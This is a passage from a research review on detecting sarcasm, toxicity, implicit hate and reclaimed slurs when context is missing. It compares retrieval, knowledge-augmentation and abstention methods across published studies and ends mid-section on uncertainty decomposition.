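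The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because scores for the same system with and without part of COMET's output rarely differed by more than a point or two in either direction. The direction may have varied for several reasons. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi used wants and effects, neither of which directly names an emotion that could clash with the words of the text. They trained on fewer than 4,000 tweets and 4,000 Reddit comments, whereas the only dataset on which Li and colleagues' system was far ahead of DC-Net had 33,373 training tweets. A classifier may need that many examples to learn when a generated sentence is useful. Publication bias may also play a part, since Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi presented their result at a workshop devoted to negative results, and other failures may have gone unpublished.

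Yu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Sentiment Dependency Graph for Sarcasm Detection*, blame the way researchers combine the two sources, arguing that simply inserting COMET's output into a sentence, or joining the numerical representations, does not work well. They instead link COMET's output to the grammatical structure of the sentence, and report that this beats earlier systems. But Min and colleagues also tried BERT on the lengthened text, and it scored 80.0 on the debate forums, higher than any system in the table, so plain insertion can evidently work.

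A more basic difficulty is that COMET has to interpret the text before it can predict what usually follows, and it can take sarcasm literally. One text in Min and colleagues' data praises a "very cool country" where a medical bill of ten thousand dollars is low, and COMET predicted that the writer feels happy. In another, the writer looks forward to a weekend of "work work work", and COMET predicted a promotion and, again, happiness. In both cases, the added feeling matches the literal meaning and hides the contrast it was supposed to reveal. Min and colleagues therefore trained their network to give less weight to unhelpful words, including "happy" in both examples. This filter improved the score on three datasets and slightly lowered it on the fourth.

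COMET also receives only the text, so by the data processing argument its output can't add information about the particular author or occasion. At best, it makes general knowledge easier for a classifier to use. This helps a language model less if the model already has that knowledge.

### Looking up unknown words

A web search can add information that is in neither the text nor the model. Iskandardinata, Christian and Suhartono (2025), in *Context-Aware Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting for Sarcasm Detection*, used searches to help small language models with Indonesian tweets, which mix Indonesian with Javanese and other regional languages and contain a lot of slang. Their system works in five steps:

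1. The model reads the tweet and lists the words that it does not recognise or cannot work out.
2. A program searches Google for each word and splits the pages it finds into short passages.
3. A formula called BM25 ranks the passages.
4. The model condenses the best passages into a definition of a sentence or two.
5. The definitions join the tweet in the six-question prompt that Lee and colleagues designed, and the model chooses a label.

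BM25 scores a passage D for a query q by adding up a value for each query word:

score = Σ IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. IDF is larger for words that occur in few passages. The constants are usually k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. In a passage of average length, one occurrence of the word multiplies its IDF by 1, and ten occurrences multiply it by 1.96. The multiplier never exceeds 2.2, so a passage can't reach the top just by repeating a word. The formula takes little compute and is good at finding passages that contain the word, but it doesn't account for which of the word's meanings the tweet uses.

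The researchers tested Qwen-3 and Llama-3, plus Llama-3.1 on the sitcom lines in MUStARD only. Each model has 8 billion parameters. On some datasets they also tried a method that takes less computation and doesn't use a search. A separate program picks out the names in a text, and the model defines them from its stored knowledge. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Added to the prompt | Indonesian tweets, Qwen-3 | Indonesian tweets, Llama-3 | English tweets, Qwen-3 | English tweets, Llama-3 |
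|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.517 | 0.479 | 0.754 | 0.761 |
| Web definitions | 0.611 | **0.481** | 0.763 | 0.790 |
| Web definitions and two worked examples | **0.616** | 0.459 | 0.760 | 0.748 |
| The model's own definitions | – | – | 0.767 | **0.795** |
| The model's own definitions and two worked examples | – | – | **0.787** | 0.757 |

The largest gain came from giving Qwen-3 web definitions for the Indonesian tweets. About a quarter of these tweets are sarcastic, since an older model that seems to have called all of them sarcastic was right 24.9% of the time. Given that share, the other published scores imply that Qwen-3 without definitions recognised about 35% of the sarcastic tweets and 69% of the sincere ones, which is hardly better than guessing. With definitions, it recognised about 57% and 70%. It therefore found many more sarcastic tweets without raising more false alarms,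 as one would expect if the definitions helped it understand them. The worked examples mainly made it more cautious about calling tweets sarcastic. It then recognised about 47% of the sarcastic tweets and 77% of the sincere ones, so macro-F1 barely changed.

Llama-3 gained almost nothing from the same procedure. Iskandardinata and colleagues think its Indonesian is too weak for it to use a definition written in that language. A retrieved fact helps only if the model can interpret it and connect it to the rest of the text.

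On the English tweets, both models did slightly better with their own definitions than with definitions from the web. These tweets come from the 2018 irony competition, which left out irony that needs more context, so a search had little to add. The gains probably come from making the model write down the information it already has about a name before it interprets the tweet. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because one method defined words that the model had listed as unknown and the other defined names.

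On the sitcom lines in MUStARD, the models' own definitions raised macro-F1 from 0.642 to 0.656 for Qwen-3 and from 0.603 to 0.644 for Llama-3.1, but lowered it from 0.635 to 0.590 for Llama-3. The researchers have no firm explanation for why the two Llama versions changed in opposite directions. The test has only 690 lines, so chance could account for much of the difference.

The best result from supplying definitions for Indonesian tweets came from Qwen-3, which labelled 69.9% of them correctly when given definitions and examples. Answering "not sarcastic" every time would score about 75%, though it would find no sarcasm. XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on labelled Indonesian tweets, reached 88.9%. Definitions explain the words, but not which tweets Indonesian users call sarcastic.

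### When the search finds the wrong thing

Many of the retrieved definitions were right. The system found that "wkwk" represents laughter, that "kw" refers to counterfeit goods, and that IPB is a university in Bogor. But for "cie", which Indonesians say to tease a couple, it returned the Commission Internationale de l'Éclairage, an organisation that sets standards for light and colour. A model that uses this definition will misread a tweet about two people flirting as one about lighting.

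The program searched for each word without any other text from the tweet, which makes such mistakes likely. Including a few neighbouring words in the query would make them less likely. The researchers instead instructed the model to use a definition only if it was directly relevant, which helps only if the model can detect that a definition doesn't fit.

The system also depends on the model identifying which words it needs to look up. Familiar words with a local meaning are harder to list than completely unfamiliar ones such as "wkwk". A model that handles the English word "ginger" correctly is unlikely to look it up in a Nigerian Pidgin post, where it can mean motivation. Without that search, the model misreads the post just as it would have without the system.

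*Nek Minit*, a study of Australian and Indian English, provides some evidence of this limitation. It tested Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model, on 150 sarcastic texts from each country and 150 in American English. The model could explain the sarcasm, answer "not sarcastic", or reply that it needed more context. In one version of the test, the model could identify gaps in its knowledge and search the web before answering. The table shows the number of each of the two kinds of wrong answer out of 150.

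| | Indian English: needs context | Indian English: "not sarcastic" | Australian English: needs context | Australian English: "not sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 43 | 18 | 9 | 36 |
| With web search | 4 | 18 | 1 | 36 |
| Structured prompt, no search | 13 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Searching cut the number of cases in which the model said it lacked context from 43 to 4, but it did not reduce the number of texts that the model wrongly labeled sincere. (The paper's discussion attributes this drop to the "not sarcastic" errors, but its own counts contradict that.) A search usually let the model answer when it had reported missing context, but apparently nothing prompted it to look for contrary facts once it had accepted a text's literal meaning. On the American texts, where the model already did very well, searching raised the number of "not sarcastic" errors from 4 to 8.

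The structured prompt in the last row, also adapted from Lee and colleagues' method, did better overall than searching, with 136 correct answers out of 150 on the Indian texts, compared with 128. But every text in this test was sarcastic, so a program that always answered "sarcastic" would get a perfect score. A prompt that leads the model to look for a hidden meaning will get more of these texts right even if it would also find hidden meanings in sincere posts. The same problem affects some of the benefit of searching, since a model that guesses "sarcastic" instead of asking for context also scores a point.

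The quality of the explanations is a partial check on this, because a model that only guesses can't easily explain the joke. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 0 to 5 against one written by a person from the country concerned. On the Indian texts, the average rose from 2.62 to 3.31 with searching and to 3.76 with the structured prompt. On the Australian texts, it rose only from 2.92 to 2.99 with searching, and to 3.98 with the prompt. The model's stored knowledge therefore probably already included much of what it needed for the Australian texts.

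### Retrieving labelled examples

Some systems retrieve texts that people have already labelled. *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built from several calls to GPT-4o. For each new text, it finds the three most similar sarcastic texts and the three most similar sincere ones in the training set, and GPT-4o writes a short explanation of why each has its label. Another GPT-4o prompt, the planner, uses these examples to choose one of three plans: for remarks that clash with what people would normally say, for remarks that depend on knowledge of specific people or events, or for simple irony. Each plan uses a different set of prompts, called "agents", each of which analyses one aspect of the text, such as its literal meaning or its exaggeration. A final prompt combines their reports and gives a probability of sarcasm.

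The average macro-F1 on four datasets was 77.74, compared with 67.75 for GPT-4o with a simple instruction. The researchers then removed one part at a time.

| Part removed | Average macro-F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.74 | – |
| Knowledge agent | 75.31 | 2.43 |
| Rhetoric agent | 75.17 | 2.57 |
| Retrieved examples | 75.05 | 2.69 |
| Incongruity agent | 74.65 | 3.09 |
| Planner | 74.47 | 3.27 |

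The knowledge agent does not consult any outside source, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as retrieving facts and cultural information. Its prompt asks GPT-4o to name the people and events in the text, recall what people commonly think of them, and judge how much this matters for the sarcasm. The 2.43-point loss therefore measures the benefit of asking a model to write down stored knowledge. It is the smallest loss in the table, but the losses are too similar to rank with any confidence.

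The scores also contain a small error. The researchers report a macro-F1 of 87.10 and an accuracy of 86.30% on the tweets from the 2018 competition, but macro-F1 cannot be higher than accuracy when there are only two labels. The average is therefore at least 0.2 points too high.

The retrieved examples come from outside the text, but they don't seem to supply missing facts. They helped most on the 2018 tweets, which needed the least outside knowledge, raising macro-F1 from 80.90 to the reported 87.10. They changed nothing on the sitcom lines, which often depend on the characters and the scene. The six labelled neighbours most likely show the model what a particular dataset's annotators tend to call sarcastic, which a classifier trained on that dataset also learns.

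Similar examples can also mislead the system. One sincere tweet in the test joked about people who refer to themselves in the plural and mentioned another account. The search returned sarcastic tweets that mocked people for having several accounts or only nine followers. These resembled the new tweet mainly because they were also about Twitter accounts. The planner described the tweet as "indirect mockery" and passed that description to the agents. One agent found "mild irony", and another rated the incongruity 6 out of 10. The final prompt treated these weak signs as agreement and gave an 85% probability of sarcasm. But the agents' reports were not independent evidence, because all of them had received the same misleading description.

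This may have happened often, since 97% of the system's errors on the 2018 tweets were sincere tweets that it called sarcastic. Zhou and colleagues add that the system does badly on new memes and other forms of sarcasm unlike any of its stored examples. It also took an average of 19 seconds per text, which would be a problem for labeling millions of posts.

Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, have a model generate the background instead of retrieving it. One agent rates how positive the literal words are, from −1 to 1. Another writes a typical situation in which someone might post the text, and a third rates how people would normally feel about that situation, on the same scale. The text is a candidate for sarcasm if the two ratings have opposite signs. For the sentence about leaving a much-loved film at the interval, the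 words are positive but people usually find the situation disappointing, so the signs differ. For "Great." after an election, the text doesn't show whether the author's side won, so the generated situation may be wrong and the method can't separate the sarcastic authors from the sincere ones.

### Adding only what is missing

All these systems risk burying a useful fact in text that the model doesn't need. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *SEAF*, using posts that combine text with two to four pictures. They had Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that accepts images, write a neutral analysis of each post. The analysis described the pictures, summarised the text, noted any mismatch between them, and gave a sentence of background on each person, brand or cultural reference that a general reader might not know. The prompt forbade the model to say whether the post was sarcastic.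 A separate classifier, trained on 7,583 labelled posts, then made that decision.

The researchers kept everything else the same and varied only which part of the analysis they added to the post's text.

| Added to the text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.70 |
| Background on people and references | **85.96** |
| The complete analysis, including the background | 83.83 |
| The complete analysis without the background | 83.45 |
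| A summary as long as the background | 83.07 |

The background alone added 2.26 points, but the complete analysis, which contains the same background, added only 0.13. Most of the extra text described pictures that the classifier could already process directly. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since a summary of the same length as the background lowered the score. Cutting off long inputs doesn't explain it either, because only 4.4% of the complete analyses exceeded the limit.

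A further comparison supports this explanation. When Wan and colleagues gave the complete analysis to a classifier that received no pictures, macro-F1 rose by 1.55 points. When they gave it to one that received the pictures, and so already had the information, macro-F1 did not improve (−0.05).

In one of their examples, a post responds to Joe Biden's pardon of his son in December 2024. It makes fun of the claim that this was not nepotism by inventing a pardon for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and its pictures include a bear. Describing the people and the bear does not explain the joke. The joke makes sense to a reader who knows about the real pardon and about an incident with a bear in Central Park in 2014, which became public in August 2024.

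The complete system reached 86.17, compared with 73.01 for the best of seven language models that labelled the posts without training, and 68.78 for GPT-5.4. Using a general model to supply facts and a trained classifier to decide worked much better here than asking a general model to do both. The background still comes from the stored knowledge of Qwen3-VL-8B, so it can't cover anything that happened after that model's training. Replacing it with the newer Qwen3.8-flash did not improve the score, which was 86.09 when the new model analysed only the test posts and 83.37 when the researchers retrained the classifier on its analyses.

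### When a search can correct the label

A search can correct a label only if the missing fact is public, the model does not already know it, and the search finds it. The Indonesian slang met all three conditions for Qwen-3, except that the search did not find the fact needed for "cie". For most of the English tweets from the 2018 competition, the model already knew the relevant fact. Larger models than the ones in these experiments will know more slang and more public figures, so searches will help them less often. Searches should remain useful for recent events, which no model can have learned in training, and for people and places that few texts mention.

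Much of the sarcasm that people write for their friends doesn't meet the first condition. A search can't explain the *iSarcasm* tweet about the "entertaining" writer at a book signing unless someone else wrote about the incident. In the election example, a search would show who won, but the winner is the same for all 100 people who wrote "Great.", so the lowest possible error stays at 30%.

Even when some of the missing facts are public, searching for every post can do more harm than good. As an invented example, suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 posts correctly, and 30 of its 100 errors are due to public facts it doesn't know. Searching finds the right fact for 20 of these and corrects their labels. If the system searches for every post, and irrelevant results mislead the model on 3% of the 900 it had right, it gains 20 correct labels and loses 27. If it searches for only 200 posts, including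 the 30, it still gains 20 but loses only about 5. It therefore matters whether a system can tell which posts need a search.

The search also needs the right query. "The trains are running beautifully today" contains no unknown words or names, so a model that looks up only unfamiliar terms would not search for anything. A query about that day's rail services would reveal the strike if the input includes the date and place of the post.

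## What happens when offensive or coded language is judged without its context?

Online platforms use text classifiers to find abusive posts, and a wrong label can lead a platform to remove a harmless remark or leave an attack in place. The missing context may be the comment that a post answers, a meaning that only some readers know, the speaker's identity, or an accompanying picture, and a web search often can't supply it.

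### The previous comment

On a Wikipedia discussion page, someone replied "Great argument!" to a person who had just called someone else "inherently stupid". Without that context, the reply looks friendly. To measure how often such context matters, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, asked two groups of paid online workers to judge which of 250 Wikipedia comments were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment.

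The group that saw the context and the group that did not disagreed about 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine seemed toxic only with context and four only without it. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with context, because only three people in each group judged each comment, and two sets of three people will sometimes disagree even when they see the same thing. A larger sample gives firmer evidence that context matters. Workers who saw the context called 151 of 10,000 comments toxic, while workers who did not see it called 59 of another 10,000 toxic.

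Pavlopoulos and colleagues then trained classifiers on these comments, some with the previous comment in the input and some without. BERT ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about equally well either way, with an AUC between 73% and 76%. They also tested Perspective API, a Google service that scores how toxic a text is likely to seem. Attaching the previous comment raised its AUC from 79.3% to 81.9%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

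The researchers found no evidence that context improves toxicity classifiers. But each test set of 2,000 comments contained only about 30 toxic ones, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Why a rare effect disappears in an average

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, used 10,000 comments that had each been judged by ten people without context. Five new people then judged each comment together with the one before it. The share of people who called a comment toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. When the researchers converted these shares to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of comments kept the same label.

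Context made comments look less toxic more often than it made them look more toxic. "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile without the previous comment, which asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Xenos and colleagues describe this as consistent with the Wikipedia study, but workers in that study found more toxicity when they saw the context. The two sets of comments may differ, or the five new judges may have been more lenient than the original ten.

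Average scores can hide the benefit of context because 94.7% of labels stay the same when people see it. A classifier that perfectly predicted the labels people give when they see only the comment would get every context-dependent label wrong, but it would still agree with 94.7% of the labels people give in context. A classifier that also got half of the context-dependent labels right would score about 97.4%, but that gain would vanish if the extra text misled it on 3% of the other comments. Still, on a site that receives a million comments a day, the 5.3% whose labels depend on context would amount to 53,000 comments a day.

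Xenos and colleagues therefore looked separately at the comments that depend most on context. They defined a comment's sensitivity as:

δ = share calling it toxic without context − share calling it toxic with context

Attaching the previous comment made no visible difference to Perspective API's error across all comments, but it clearly reduced the error among comments where δ was at least 0.2 in either direction.

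The researchers also trained BERT to estimate δ from the comment alone. It identified context-sensitive comments with an AUC of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, and a simple version that also received the previous comment did no better. A reader can tell that a reply such as "NO!!" depends on the previous comment without seeing that comment.

A platform could use such estimates to tell human moderators when to read the previous comment. Showing them the whole conversation takes time and may not work. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave workers all the earlier comments, the workers tended to ignore them.

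### Meanings that only some readers know

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) define implicit hate speech as coded or indirect language that disparages people for characteristics such as race or gender. They collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups, filtered out those with openly abusive words, and had people label the rest. They sorted the implicit hate into six kinds: white grievance, incitement to violence, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats.

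One ironic example is the tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". From an ordinary account, this could be a complaint about outsourcing. Because the researchers knew what kind of group the tweet came from, they read it as an attack on Disney for supposedly hiring people who are not white, but their classifiers received only the text.

The best classifier, a version of BERT with extra training examples, had an F1 of 70.4 out of 100 for separating implicit hate from other tweets. Perspective API scored 55.2. ElSherief and colleagues also tried adding background knowledge by matching words in each tweet to entries in two knowledge collections, Wikidata and ConceptNet, and giving BERT a numerical summary of the entries. Neither collection helped, as the F1 was 69.9 with Wikidata and 69.3 with ConceptNet.

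The researchers suggest that the task requires more reasoning about how the people and groups in a tweet relate to each other. The added knowledge was probably also the wrong kind, since a numerical summary of the entry for "Islam" can hardly convey what a particular hate group believes about Muslims.

Of 100 hateful tweets that the best classifier missed, 15 contained coded symbols such as #WPWW, which stands for "white pride world wide", and 11 required common sense about social relations. The classifier also wrongly flagged harmless tweets that contained words such as "Jew" and "Black", because these words are common in hateful tweets. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) separates implicit hate that mainly requires factual knowledge to recognize from implicit hate that requires reasoning, on the grounds that treating them alike makes both harder to detect.

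A dog whistle is an expression that has a second meaning for insiders besides its ordinary one. Most listeners take "cosmopolitan" to mean well-travelled, but some antisemites take it to mean Jewish. The speaker shares more background knowledge with insiders than with the rest of the audience, and can deny the second meaning if anyone objects.

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, mostly from American politics, and asked GPT-3 what they meant. The model gave the hidden meaning 8.5% of the time with a plain prompt and 54.3% of the time when the prompt defined dog whistles and hinted that the meaning was secret. GPT-3 had therefore stored many of these meanings but did not use them when given the plain prompt, much like other models with indirect answers. It did worse on internet slang than on phrases from political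 speeches.

The researchers also filled 237 templates for hateful sentences with the usual name of a group, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective API rated the sentences with dog whistles as the least toxic, although the rest of each sentence was just as hateful.

Recognising a dog whistle in a real sentence is harder than explaining one, because most uses of a coded word are innocent. "Soy" usually refers to a bean, but it can also mock a man as weak and effeminate. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models on 100 sentences, half of which contained dog whistles. The best model, Google's Gemini, correctly judged whether a sentence contained a dog whistle 86.7% of the time when given examples, and defined the dog whistle correctly 73.5% of the time. Online workers scored 66.8% and 47.3%.

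Kruk and colleagues used a language model to find sentences in which a known term had its coded meaning, and collected 16,550 examples from Reddit and the US Congress. Because a model chose the examples, the collection probably contains few of the uses that models are worst at recognising.

Newer models are better at noticing that a text is coded than at finding the coded passages. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether Chinese texts contained coded language 84.3% of the time when its prompt listed the ways people disguise what they mean. But it found only 62% of the coded passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 66%. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded Chinese reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, and DeepSeek-V3.2 best balanced the two.

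### How quickly word lists go out of date

Dog whistles stop working once outsiders understand them, so their users keep inventing new ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues call their glossary a record of "a moving target". In the 1988 presidential election, George Bush's campaign ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed a rape while on leave from prison. The advertisement appealed to white voters' fears without mentioning race. Critics soon called it racist, and mentions of Horton in Congress came increasingly from liberal members.

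Some everyday words gain a hostile meaning and keep the old one. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, narrowed 21,263 entries from existing lists of abusive words down to 19 such words, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". Putting "snowflake" on a list flags weather reports as well as insults, but leaving it off misses the insults. Franzese and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the macro-F1 of classifiers trained on labelled posts fell by more than 10% to 15% on posts written long before or after the training posts.

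In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers attribute the drop to old word associations. For example, a model may take "gammon" to mean ham and miss the newer political insult.

However, the share of hateful posts also appears to have fallen from about 50% to 29%, based on the non-hateful scores of a small model that labelled every post non-hateful. When a label becomes rarer, its F1 drops even if the classifier is just as good. GPT-4o's scores for the two labels imply that it recognised about 81% of the hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, while the share of other posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. Most of its apparent decline is therefore probably due to hateful posts becoming rarer.

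In a second experiment, which isolates the effect of new words better, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that left the meaning unchanged. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the models changed more than 10%. The models' rankings on four standard hate speech tests did not predict how well they handled change over time.

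### Who is speaking

Members of some groups use slurs that target their own group to express pride or affection, which scholars call reclaiming the word. The same post can therefore be friendly from a member and abusive from an outsider. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) includes a definition of harmful speech that counts a pejorative slur as harmful if "an outgroup member" uses it. Applying that rule requires knowing or assuming whether the post's author belongs to the group.

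Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. Members of each group said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if its author was a member and then if the author was an outsider. The researchers compared the share who said yes with Perspective API's 0-to-1 score for attacks on identity.

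| Slur against | Average gap if the author is a member | Average gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Gay people | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Perspective API scores posts without information about who wrote them. For posts containing the slur against Black people, its scores are much closer to the scores people want when the author is not Black than when the author is Black. Black users who reclaim the word are therefore likely to have their posts flagged.

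Other errors came from missing general knowledge. Perspective API gave a high score to a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once because the post used the British slang word for them. It also gave a high score to a post that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname.

Knowing the author's group would not settle every case. Even when annotators assumed the author was a member, they agreed little on whether the use was reclaimed (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.05 and 0.18 for the three words). In interviews, annotators attributed some of these differences to their upbringing and personal experience.

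In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation models and four general-use language models on the same posts. The models' agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa. Labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, both with extra definitions in the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

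These results make the models look somewhat worse than they are. WildGuard was designed mainly to check users' requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The labels also come from people who had to assume that the author was a member of the group, and often disagreed even then. No model, however capable, could have matched these labels closely from the text alone.

### The same words over another picture

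The caption "Time to take out the rubbish" is harmless over a photograph of bin bags but hateful over a photograph of a family outside a mosque. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) describes a dataset of memes that Facebook built around this kind of pair. After people had rated a meme hateful, the researchers looked for the smallest change to its picture or caption that would make it harmless, and they called the harmless version a benign confounder.

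According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), 40% of the memes in the evaluation sets are hateful only when words and picture combine, and 10% are hateful through one of them alone. Another 20% are made harmless by a changed picture, 20% by a changed caption, and the remaining 10% are ordinary harmless memes. If every meme with a changed picture shares its caption with a hateful one in the same set, a classifier that reads only captions must get one of each pair wrong. Its error rate is then at least 20%, however much it knows about the world.

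Classifiers given both the words and the picture of a meme still did badly at first. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) reports that leading systems were 64.73% accurate, well below people's accuracy. Some later test memes are harder because the organisers chose ones that a model called VisualBERT had mislabelled. Scores on those memes probably understate how well similar models would do on ordinary ones.

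### What moderation systems do about missing context

Many platforms have used Perspective API, which Google is retiring. Chance and Chang report that platforms are turning to language models that receive the rules as ordinary text. Meta's Llama Guard 3 prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Google's ShieldGemma has a rule that names racial slurs but allows positive references to a group. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation gives scores for hate and harassment, and its users must choose the score at which to act. None of these rules, as Chance and Chang describe them, depends on who is speaking.

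Chance and Chang argue that affectionate use of a slur within the group it targets does not break Meta's rule, since it demeans nobody. Llama Guard 3 still flagged reclaimed uses of the anti-Black and anti-gay slurs at high rates.

Rewriting the rules helps some systems. When the researchers told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is allowed, its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, so the new rule helped the model tell the two apart a little, although Chance and Chang describe the drop as uniform. The model's F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but it also became more likely to miss real abuse. Similar definitions lowered the F1 of two general models, Llama 3 and WildChat. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard took no such instructions in this test.

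Removing a reclaimed slur silences the people the rule is supposed to protect, and some Black users report censoring themselves to avoid having their posts removed. Leaving a real attack in place harms its target and may drive that person from the site. How often each mistake occurs depends on how rare abuse is. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 151 of 10,000 comments are toxic, as in the Wikipedia sample, it will flag 121 toxic comments and 492 harmless ones. That may be acceptable if a person checks every flagged comment, but much less so if software deletes them automatically.

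A system that gets better at exposing antisemites' codes could also expose codes that protect people. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that many people use codes to avoid censorship by authoritarian governments, and that marginalised groups use them for safety.

### Does more context mean guessing who people are?

If a rule depends on whether the author is gay, a system has to find out or guess. The system in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) guesses by having a language model read a person's tweet and profile and estimate how likely the person is to be LGBTQ+. A second model learns to predict that estimate, and the result feeds a classifier that looks for reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. A wrong guess could get someone's post removed, and a correct one creates a record of that person's sexuality, which is dangerous in countries that punish homosexuality. The system also did no better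 than a strong BERT classifier without the guesses.

Author profiles for sarcasm raise similar privacy problems, but here the guess is about a trait for which people face persecution. Disagreement among annotators further weakens the case for guessing, because even a correct guess would often not settle the label.

A defender of such systems could reply that ignoring who the author is is not neutral. Perspective API has no information about the author, yet its scores for the slur against Black people are far more appropriate when the author is not Black. In effect, it treats every Black user who reclaims the word as an outsider. This is a good argument against relying on such scores, but it does not show that a platform should infer anyone's race. A platform could instead have a person review posts that contain these words, or consider how the people in the conversation reacted.

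Some information about a speaker, such as an account name, is also much less intrusive. Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, had language models label 803 posts about Jews or Israel, with and without the account name. The *Jüdische Allgemeine*, a German Jewish weekly, often reports antisemitic incidents, and a model that recognizes the newspaper's name is less likely to mistake its reports for antisemitism.

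Including names raised F1 slightly for most models. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.76 to 0.79 and the best model, Gemma 4 31B, from 0.82 to 0.83, but the small Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.56 to 0.51. Precision changed by no more than about four points for most models, although Wiedemann and Wehrend say that names drastically reduced false positives.

The method works best for newspapers and public figures, because the model already has information about them. A private person's name adds almost nothing except perhaps a hint of ethnicity or religion, and a model that used such hints would again be inferring the author's identity.

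## How can a classifier tell that it knows too little to decide?

A classifier can abstain, either by giving no label or by asking for more information. The usual method is to set a confidence threshold, so that the classifier gives its preferred label only if it assigns that label a high enough probability.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats such a system as a pair of functions. One chooses a label f(x), and the other, g(x), is 1 if the system gives the label and 0 if it abstains. Two numbers describe its performance:

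coverage = share of texts with g(x) = 1

selective risk = error rate on those texts

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts say only "Great." A classifier labels them all "not sarcastic" with 70% confidence and gets 30 wrong. It labels the other 900 with more than 90% confidence and gets 27 wrong. If it answers every time, it makes 57 errors, a risk of 5.7%. If it abstains when its confidence is below 80%, it leaves the "Great." posts unlabeled, so coverage falls to 90% and risk to 3%.

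Trying every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies the method to scientific reasoning from evidence. It summarises the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, and by the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

The best threshold for abstaining depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. If abstentions go to a person who always finds the right label, and each one is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 20%.

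### What a low score leaves open

A classifier may report 55% confidence because the text is ambiguous even in context, because the model has not learned a word in it, or because the input leaves out who wrote it. A dictionary might fix the problem of the unknown word, and the author's earlier posts might fix the problem of the unknown author, but the score is the same in all three cases.

*Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) includes a real example similar to "Great.", in which a model wrongly labelled the reply "Cause the whole system is rigged" as sarcastic. Judging by the words alone, the writer could be mocking people who believe in election rigging, but many Americans sincerely believed in it in 2016.

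Researchers often use a model's uncertainty to predict its errors, but ambiguity interferes with this. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a 2025 proof about two common kinds of uncertainty estimate, one based on how consistent a model's answers are and the other on how much several models disagree. The proof guarantees that these estimates track a model's lack of knowledge only when the questions are unambiguous. On ambiguous questions, their performance fell almost to chance.

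One way to separate the causes is to vary the missing information and see whether the answer changes. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), a program writes several possible clarifications of an input, and the model answers once with each. The part of the uncertainty due to the unclear input is then:

entropy of the averaged answer − average entropy of the separate answers

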